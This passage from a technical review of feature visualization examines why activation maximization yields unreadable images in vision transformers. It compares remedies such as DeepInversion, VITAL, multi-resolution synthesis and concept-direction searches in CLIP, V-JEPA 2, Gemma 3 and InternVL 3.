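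Reliable prediction requires strong knowledge about the unit. It works, for instance, when the unit's activation is a linear function of one input number, but usually not when it is a linear function of many. A weaker guarantee is possible for units whose activation can change only slowly as the image changes, which is one more reason adversarially trained networks might be easier to explain.

These are worst cases, and trained networks may seldom contain such units. People do predict activations from optimized images better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues looked for evidence of the theorem's practical effect in 84 units of GoogLeNet, using the human scores from Zimmermann and colleagues' study. They started the search from a photograph and measured the angle by which the gradient turned between the first steps. People tended to understand a unit better when this angle was smaller, with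 a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the score. The correlation was weaker over the full 512 steps, and a second measure of the path's straightness showed no correlation.

The theorem applies to any architecture, and the researchers note that it also covers strongly exciting photographs. It limits how much a readable image can be trusted, but it does not explain why some networks produce unreadable images.

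### Batch normalization as a record of natural activity

One way to prevent unnatural internal states is to penalize them, and many convolutional networks already store the statistics needed to do so. During training, a batch normalization layer rescales each channel using its mean and variance over the current batch of photographs. It also keeps running averages of both, which the network uses after training. These averages roughly describe how each channel behaves on real images.

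DeepInversion, which *Dreaming to Distill* (2019) introduced, uses this record. Its purpose was to recreate substitute training images from a network whose original photographs are no longer available, so that a smaller network could learn from them. Ghiasi and colleagues give its penalty as:

R(x) = Σ_k ( ‖μ_k(x) − μ̂_k‖ + ‖σ²_k(x) − σ̂²_k‖ )

For each layer k, μ_k(x) and σ²_k(x) are the channels' means and variances over the current batch of optimized images, and μ̂_k and σ̂²_k are the stored averages. The penalty is small when each channel's mean and variance are close to their values on photographs. The search still raises the class score, but the penalty increases if it does so through abnormal activity.

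The penalty's effect depends heavily on how many images the program optimizes together. Suppose a wheel detector has an activation of 5 on the 2 percent of photographs that contain wheels and 0 on the others, so its stored mean is 0.1. A batch of images with many different subjects can match this mean if one or two show a wheel, but a single image of a bird can match it only by including a trace of a wheel. In tests by Görgün and colleagues, CLIP recognised 29.9 percent of DeepInversion's images from a ResNet50 when the program optimized 64 at a time, and 4.7 percent when it optimized them one at a time.

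A standard ViT uses layer normalization instead of batch normalization. Layer normalization rescales each token by the mean and variance of the token's own entries, so the network doesn't store averages over photographs. DeepInversion's penalty compares the optimized image with those averages, so it can't be used to keep a ViT's activations close to natural ones. Some networks without attention, such as ConvNeXt, also use layer normalization, and Ghiasi and colleagues point out that the penalty is unavailable for some convolutional networks and for networks that mix patches with learned matrices.

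ViTs' lack of stored batch normalization statistics can explain why one successful remedy doesn't carry over to them, but not why ordinary activation maximization fails on them. The Fourier parameterization and MACO never use these statistics, even on networks that have them. VGG16, designed before batch normalization, yields readable images without them. Researchers could also obtain equivalent statistics for a ViT by running photographs through it and recording the means and variances, so batch normalization only removes the need for the photographs.

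Plug-In Inversion raises a further doubt, because it produced recognisable images from ViT-B/32 without reference to natural activations, and its ColorShift step pushes colours away from those of photographs. Ghiasi and colleagues suspect that a penalty favouring natural-looking images can let the search score highly with natural colours and textures that do not form a clear object. They found some DeepInversion images confusing in this way. When they started DeepInversion from a finished Plug-In Inversion image, the result largely kept its clear layout and gained natural colours.

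### VITAL: matching the activity of real photographs

VITAL, a method by Görgün and colleagues, goes further than DeepInversion and works on ViTs. The goal is an image whose activations resemble those of chosen photographs, rather than one that maximizes a unit. For a class such as "goldfish", the researchers run 50 random training photographs of goldfish through the network and record the activations in five layers. They then adjust the pixels of a new image until its activations in those layers have a similar distribution.

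The comparison works by sorting. Suppose an eye-detecting channel has the values 9, 1, 8 and 7 at four positions in the new image. In each photograph, the program sorts the channel's values from highest to lowest, and it then averages the highest values, the second-highest values and so on. Say these averages are 6, 2, 1 and 0. The program assigns the averages to the new image by rank, so the position with 9 gets a target of 6, the one with 8 gets 2, the one with 7 gets 1 and the one with 1 gets 0. The loss is the average squared difference:

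[ (9 − 6)² + (8 − 2)² + (7 − 1)² + (1 − 0)² ] / 4 = 20.5

Reducing this loss keeps one strong eye and weakens the other two, whereas maximizing the channel's sum would have strengthened all three. Matching distributions therefore directly discourages the repeated fragments that spoil many optimized images. It also captures more than the mean and variance, which Görgün and colleagues found too crude a summary because activations often don't follow a bell curve.

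The table shows how often CLIP named the right class for each method's images, in percent. Görgün and colleagues ran all the methods themselves.

| Network | MACO | DeepInversion | VITAL | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 3.9 | not applicable | 68.2 | 64.8 |
| ViT-L/32 | 17.5 | not applicable | 56.0 | 65.8 |
| ConvNeXt | 7.2 | not applicable | 63.5 | 65.7 |
| DenseNet121 | 9.3 | 10.0 | 58.7 | 70.6 |
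| ResNet50 | 12.9 | 29.9 | 66.6 | 69.1 |

On ViT-L/16, CLIP's recognition rate rose from 3.9 to 68.2 percent, slightly above its rate on real photographs. People also found the images clearer. In a study with 58 participants, those who labeled images without hints came much closer to the correct class with VITAL's images than with the other methods' images.

VITAL changes pixels by following gradients through the network, as activation maximization does, and it produced recognisable images on a large transformer with ordinary training. So neither the patch grid nor the size of the network prevents gradients from producing a recognisable image, and the image they produce depends on the objective.

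VITAL's loss ignores where in the image an activation occurs, so the parts of an object can still end up in unrealistic arrangements, as they did in a husky generated from ViT-L/32 and a Persian cat from ResNet50. VITAL produced no clear image from ViT-L/32 for some classes, including "scorpion" and "water snake".

### What the reference photographs contribute

The comparison between MACO and VITAL changes several things at once, because VITAL constrains the internal states, does not maximize the unit, and uses photographs of what the search is meant to find. When the target is a class score, VITAL's standard objective does not include that score. The class affects the result only through the choice of photographs, so a search for "goldfish" that used photographs of lemons should produce a lemon.

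The method still works with only a few photographs, as CLIP recognised 57.6 percent of the images made with five photographs per class, against 66.6 percent with 50. The information has to pass through the network, so a detail that none of the chosen layers register can't reach the image. But this excludes little, because a network's first block registers the colours and edges of almost anything, and Görgün and colleagues found that matching only the first and last blocks of a ResNet50 gave high-quality images.

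The method can optionally weight each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributed to the chosen unit. Görgün and colleagues do this for inner neurons and, in some tests, for class scores. With this weighting, the ResNet50 image for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, showed mainly the cap and the colour of its spores. Without it, the image showed a more complete mushroom, with a stem that apparently came from the photographs and mattered little to the class score. They describe this as a trade-off between an image that people find easy to understand and one that is faithful to the network's reasoning.

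VITAL's success also doesn't show that unnatural internal states cause unreadable images. Readable images could instead cause natural internal states, since an image that looks like a goldfish will tend to produce the activity that goldfish photographs produce. The table compares methods on ViT-L/32. The distance is a Fréchet inception distance that Görgün and colleagues computed in the network's own last hidden layer, and lower means closer to real photographs.

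| Method on ViT-L/32 | Uses photographs of the class | Distance from photographs | Recognised by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | no | 1,983 | 10.3% |
| MACO | no | 2,319 | 17.5% |
| Plug-In Inversion | no | 293 | 38.5% |
| VITAL | yes | 147 | 56.0% |

Plug-In Inversion uses no photographs and constrains no layer, yet its images put the last hidden layer into a far more natural state than MACO's did. Its better images must have come from the transformations and the staged search, with the natural activity as a by-product. More natural activity broadly goes with more recognisable images here, but MACO and Fourier are an exception. CLIP recognised more of MACO's images than Fourier's, even though MACO's produced internal activity further from that of photographs. The same happened on ConvNeXt and DenseNet121.

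DeepInversion is the opposite exception. On the ResNet50, its images were closer to photographs in the last hidden layer than VITAL's (a distance of 36 versus 59), but CLIP recognised less than half as many. In a two-dimensional map of that layer for five dog breeds, DeepInversion's images lay among the photographs of the right breed, but people would still struggle to see a dog in them. The Fourier images all fell at a single point away from every photograph. Natural activations near the end of the network are evidently not enough to make an image recognisable. Earlier layers may matter more, or the activations may need to match in more detail than means and variances capture.

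Unnatural internal states have better support than excess activation as a cause of the failure, but that support comes mainly from a method that also supplies information about the target class. A cleaner experiment would record a ViT's activation distributions over photographs of all classes mixed together, then penalize departures from them while maximizing a single class score, such as goldfish. The photographs would provide information about natural activity but not about goldfish in particular, so a recognisable goldfish would indicate that unnatural states had caused the failure. The experiment would need to optimize many images at once, for the same reason as DeepInversion. ViT-L/16 would be a good first model because VITAL has already produced recognisable images from it.

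## Large transformers that did yield recognisable images

VITAL produced recognisable images from ViT-L/16, but only by using photographs of the target class. Several searches have succeeded on transformers without such photographs. Their results and the changes researchers made to get them are equally useful for testing the suspected causes of failure. For example, if a network has high-norm tokens and still gives a readable image, those tokens alone can't prevent one, though they may still make images worse.

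### Face parts from a 40-layer video model

In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Stuart Bladon and Brinnae Bent ran activation maximization through two frozen networks in a row, with no learned generator. The image first enters V-JEPA 2, a 40-layer ViT with about a billion parameters. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025, *V-JEPA 2*) trained it on more than a million hours of video to predict an internal representation of hidden parts of each clip. TRIBE v2, a model of the brain, then uses V-JEPA 2's activations at layers 20 and 39 to predict how strongly about 20,000 points on the surface of a person's brain would respond in an fMRI scanner.

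The unit is the average predicted response over one brain region. For the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects, the average covers 104 points. V-JEPA 2 takes 64 video frames as input, so the program repeats one still image.

The image prior is unusually strict. The program stores the image as Fourier components on a 64 by 64 grid and sets all higher frequencies to zero when it builds the full 256 by 256 pixel image. The fastest wave therefore completes 32 cycles across the image, or two per 16-pixel patch, compared with 128 cycles in an unrestricted image. The main runs were also in greyscale. With both limits, the search adjusts 64² = 4,096 numbers instead of 256² × 3 = 196,608. The grid removes most fast waves, whereas the usual frequency weight only slows their growth. Bladon and Bent describe no jitter or other random transformations.

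In simplified notation, the search maximizes:

(mean response in the region) − β · (mean response elsewhere) − λ‖S‖²

S is the list of Fourier components, β is 1 and λ is 0.001. The researchers subtracted the response elsewhere because maximizing the region's response alone tended to excite many regions at once. For each of seven regions, they ran five searches of 3,000 steps from different random starts.

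All five images for the face area contained face parts, such as eye-like shapes, the ridge of a nose or the outline of a jaw. Images for V1, the first visual area of the cortex, showed small oriented edges, and those for V4, a later area, showed curves two to three times as large. Images for a motion-sensitive area showed radial or diagonal streaks, although every frame was identical. Those for an area that responds to places showed parallel lines that did not look like any scene. The settings were the same for every region, so these differences came from the choice of target region.

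| Image shown to the two networks | Predicted response of the face area |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimized image, greyscale | 0.339 |
| Optimized image, colour | 0.343 |

The optimized images raised the predicted response to a little over four times that of the photograph. Allowing colour increased the response by only about 1 percent, but a pink and teal high-frequency texture returned over the face. This texture was another way to excite the same target, and only the stricter prior had kept it out. V-JEPA 2 therefore responds to patterns that people can't interpret, as the non-robust features explanation predicts.

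Another ablation compared a search that began with all frequencies available against one that moved from 64 to 128 to 256 pixels. The staged search raised selectivity, the response of the face area divided by the average response of the other regions, from 3.59 to 13.33. An improvement is plausible, since Plug-In Inversion's zoom also settles the layout before the detail, but its size means little. In the main greyscale result, the positive and negative responses of the other six regions nearly cancel, leaving an average of 0.006. This gives a selectivity of about 55, which a small change in any one region would alter greatly. In greyscale, the staged search was not clearly better than staying at 64 by 64, which suggests that keeping out fine detail matters more than adding it gradually.

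The result doesn't show that a single neuron of V-JEPA 2 would give a readable image, because averaging over 104 outputs favours patterns that excite most of them over patterns that excite only a few. The targets also overlap. The image for V2 excited V1 more than V2 (0.158 against 0.138), and the image for V3 excited V4 more than V3 (0.251 against 0.179).

The factor of four is based on one portrait, and another photograph might have scored higher. The researchers also replaced one of the five face images in their main figure with the clearest face the method had produced. They acknowledge that the run with the highest activation did not clearly produce the most face-like image. Nobody who was unaware of the target judged the images.

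Still, several suspected causes of failure were present. The network uses attention, cuts images into patches, has 40 layers and is more than three times the size of ViT-L/16. The unit's activation was also far above its response to the photograph. But V-JEPA 2 uses rotary position embeddings, so this case doesn't test the effect of learned absolute ones. It doesn't settle the role of high-norm tokens either. *LeVJEPA* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2's patch tokens don't visibly separate an object from its surroundings, unlike those of a newer video model. High-norm tokens might cause that, but the comparison did not measure the tokens' norms.

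The training objective may also have helped. Assran and colleagues argue that predicting representations instead of pixels lets a network ignore details it can't predict, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. A network trained this way might respond less to fine texture than a classifier does, though the colour result shows that it still responds to some.

### Optimizing many resolutions at once

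Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, use a different image prior and aim at CLIP. Their program stores a separate image at every resolution from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224 pixels, enlarges them all to full size and adds them up:

x = grey image + Σ_r enlarge(P_r)

Here P_r is the stored image that is r pixels wide. The search changes all the stored images at each of its 100 steps to increase the similarity between CLIP's vector for the image and its vector for a chosen text. It also uses random shifts of up to 56 pixels and added noise.

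The full-size image P₂₂₄ could hold any picture by itself, including pure noise, so it is not obvious why adding smaller ones should help. The arithmetic of a gradient step gives a reason. A wave with f cycles fits only into stored images at least 2f pixels wide. Each pixel of a small stored image covers (224/r)² pixels of the full one and collects the gradient from all of them. If enlargement is perfect and the search uses plain gradient ascent, the growth of a wave per step is roughly proportional to:

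growth(f) ≈ Σ (224/r)², summed over r from 2f to 224

| Cycles across the image | Growth, many resolutions | Growth, Fourier weight, plain gradient ascent | Growth, Fourier weight, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,100 | 12,544 | 112 |
| 10 | 2,350 | 125 | 11 |
| 112 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each column gives growth relative to the fastest-growing wave. By this estimate, storing the image at many resolutions favours broad shapes far more strongly than the usual Fourier parameterization does, especially when the Fourier version is run with Adam. Fort used plain gradient steps in an earlier version of the method, so the optimizer did not cancel any of the advantage there.

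*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) optimizes an image at many resolutions and includes a step-by-step ablation. The target was a CLIP model's match to a text asking for a beautiful photograph of the University of Cambridge. Optimizing one full-size image gave only noise. Adding random pixel noise at each optimization step produced a glimpse of structure, but the picture was still mostly noise. The researchers then added jitter and finally all the resolutions. With every part in place, they found that such images looked like the text to a person. The ablation covers only one text, and its evidence is a row of pictures. Because each stage keeps the earlier additions, the ablation can't show whether many resolutions would be enough without noise and jitter.

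The 2024 work also optimised images to raise their ImageNet class scores on seven classifiers at once. The researchers asked two AI models what eight of the resulting images showed, and both answered correctly every time. Because the images were optimised on all seven classifiers together, this doesn't show that any one of them alone would have produced a recognisable image.

### One CLIP model or several

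The same question applies to *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, whose main results come from optimizing each image against three CLIP models with ViT-B/32 image encoders at once. Fort and Whitaker report that one model is enough, but that the method fails on some CLIP models for reasons they can't explain. Their ablation, like the earlier one, presents only images.

D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues (2026) report independent measurements in *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder*. They generated images for 10,000 captions and measured the Inception score and the Fréchet inception distance from real photographs. The pixel search in the table is the method from *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues, 2024), which optimizes pixels directly while randomly changing the image's geometry and colour and adding noise. CLIPAG is the adversarially trained CLIP of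 Ganz and Elad.

| Method | CLIP models guiding the search | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search | 1 | 140.1 | 4.8 |
| *Direct Ascent Synthesis* | 1 | 161.8 | 5.7 |
| *Direct Ascent Synthesis* | 3 | 121.6 | 8.4 |
| Coordinate network | 1 | 72.5 | 9.5 |
| CLIPAG | 1, adversarially trained | 42.3 | 18.7 |

With one CLIP model, storing the image at many resolutions gave a worse distance than the pixel search and a slightly better Inception score. Going from one model to three improved both. This is probably because a pattern that excites only one network contributes little when the image must also excite two others, so the search favours patterns that work on all three. Using several models therefore constrains the search strongly, but an image that excites three networks does not explain any one of them.

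D'Orazio and colleagues' own method uses a coordinate network, a small network that turns each position in the image into a colour. The search adjusts the network's weights, starting with the layers that control coarse shapes and moving to those that control detail. With a single unmodified CLIP model, its distance was half that of *Direct Ascent Synthesis*. But the search starts from a blurred picture whose caption resembles the text, and another term pulls the result towards similar photographs. As with VITAL, some of the improvement may come from the photographs.

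*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) describes a search that averages over 32 randomly altered views of the image at each of 1,000 steps. With this averaging alone, a normally trained CLIP gave interpretable images, but adversarially trained versions gave better ones with much less high-frequency noise.

These CLIP models had attention, a patch grid and ordinary training, none of which prevented recognisable content. They probably had high-norm tokens too, since *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* found many in the ViT-B version of OpenCLIP, although nobody seems to have measured them in the exact models used here. The models were not very large, so these results don't show whether the approach works in much larger networks.

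### Concepts inside Gemma 3 and InternVL 3

In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) tried *Direct Ascent Synthesis* separately on larger vision-language models, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL 3 8B, which have roughly 4 and 8 billion parameters. In each, a vision encoder turns an image into patch tokens, which a language model processes alongside text.

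The unit is a direction that stands for a word, such as "Jupiter". To find it in a given layer, the researchers record the layer's activation for the word and subtract the average for 100 other words. They then search for an image whose patch tokens point the same way:

maximize cos( Σ αᵢ (pᵢ − g), d )

Here d is the word's direction, pᵢ is the token for patch i, and g is the average patch token for a plain grey image. The weights αᵢ favour patches that already resemble the concept and, early in the search, patches near the centre, which encourages one object instead of scattered fragments. A cosine measures only direction, so making the whole sum longer does not increase it. This removes one incentive for excess activation.

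The researchers optimized images of 448 by 448 pixels for 600 steps, for more than 100 concepts at seven of Gemma's 34 layers. They asked GPT-5, which had no part in the search, what each image showed. At layer 1, given a hint such as "what animal is in the image", it recognised more than half of the animals, about half of the activities and about 70 percent of the seasons. The result for seasons is less impressive because guessing would get a quarter of them right. Without hints, GPT-5 recognised about 45 percent of the animals at layers 1 and 5, but few images from other categories. It failed to recognise famous people and nationalities at every layer, even with hints.

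The most useful result is that recognition dropped to nearly zero for almost all categories at layers 15 and 20, then partly recovered at layers 25 and 30. The vision encoder, patch grid, image prior and random shifts were the same at every layer, and layers 10 and 25 also had the same learning rate and patch weighting as layers 15 and 20. None of these can explain the drop, and neither can depth alone, since deeper layers did better.

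Wybitul and colleagues had already found a likely reason by comparing the directions for "apple" and "orange" with 100 photographs of each fruit and 100 images of white noise. In roughly layers 15 to 22, both directions were closer to the noise than to any of the photographs. An objective that scores noise above photographs does not push a search from noise toward a picture of a fruit. The problem was how the objective combined the patch tokens at those layers, because the single best-matching patch still pointed to the right fruit. Replacing the weighted average with a plain one did not help. In InternVL, the directions were not closer to noise than to the photographs, and recognition did not drop.

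Before any search, researchers could run a quick check by comparing the objective's values on photographs and on random noise. This would probably not expose the failures on class scores, since a classifier seldom gives random noise a high score for goldfish. It might explain some failures on inner units, where nobody knows in advance which images should score highly.

The recognition rates overstate how readable the images are to people. The researchers warn that a person would not easily identify many of the images GPT-5 recognised, and that some contained written words describing the concept instead of a picture. They did not count how often this happened. The method also needs a word to start from. This lets it avoid superposition by choosing a meaningful direction, but it means the method can't reveal what an unknown neuron detects. Still, in the one model tested, gradients reached recognisable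 content despite several billion parameters, attention and a patch grid.

### Inner layers of ViT-B/16

Zhu and Cangelosi provide a weaker test because they judged all their images by eye. Besides class scores, they maximized single entries of the token vector, summed over all tokens, in layers 1 to 5 of ViT-B/16. The images showed fine textures in layers 1 and 2, larger grouped patterns in layers 3 and 4, and more complex, globally organised patterns in layer 5. They had this visible structure even though superposition should make such entries hard to interpret. But these are early layers, where a network has fewer features to store, and an image can have structure without a recognisable meaning.

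In a side experiment, the researchers changed photographs slightly to make each network choose a wrong class. The changes for the ViT formed a grid or checkerboard that was absent or weaker for a ResNet50V2, and the researchers suggest that the ViT's patches cause this pattern. The ViT was not simply more fragile, since the limit on pixel changes had to be five times as large to fool it about as often as the ResNet50V2.

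Zhu and Cangelosi conclude that optimization becomes harder as models grow, especially for large ViTs, whose gradients they think carry less information. Their comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of architecture. V-JEPA 2 is more than ten times as large as their ViT, and optimizing for it still produced face parts, though with a pooled target and a very restricted image. None of these studies isolated the effect of size by using the same recipe on small and large versions of one transformer trained the same way.
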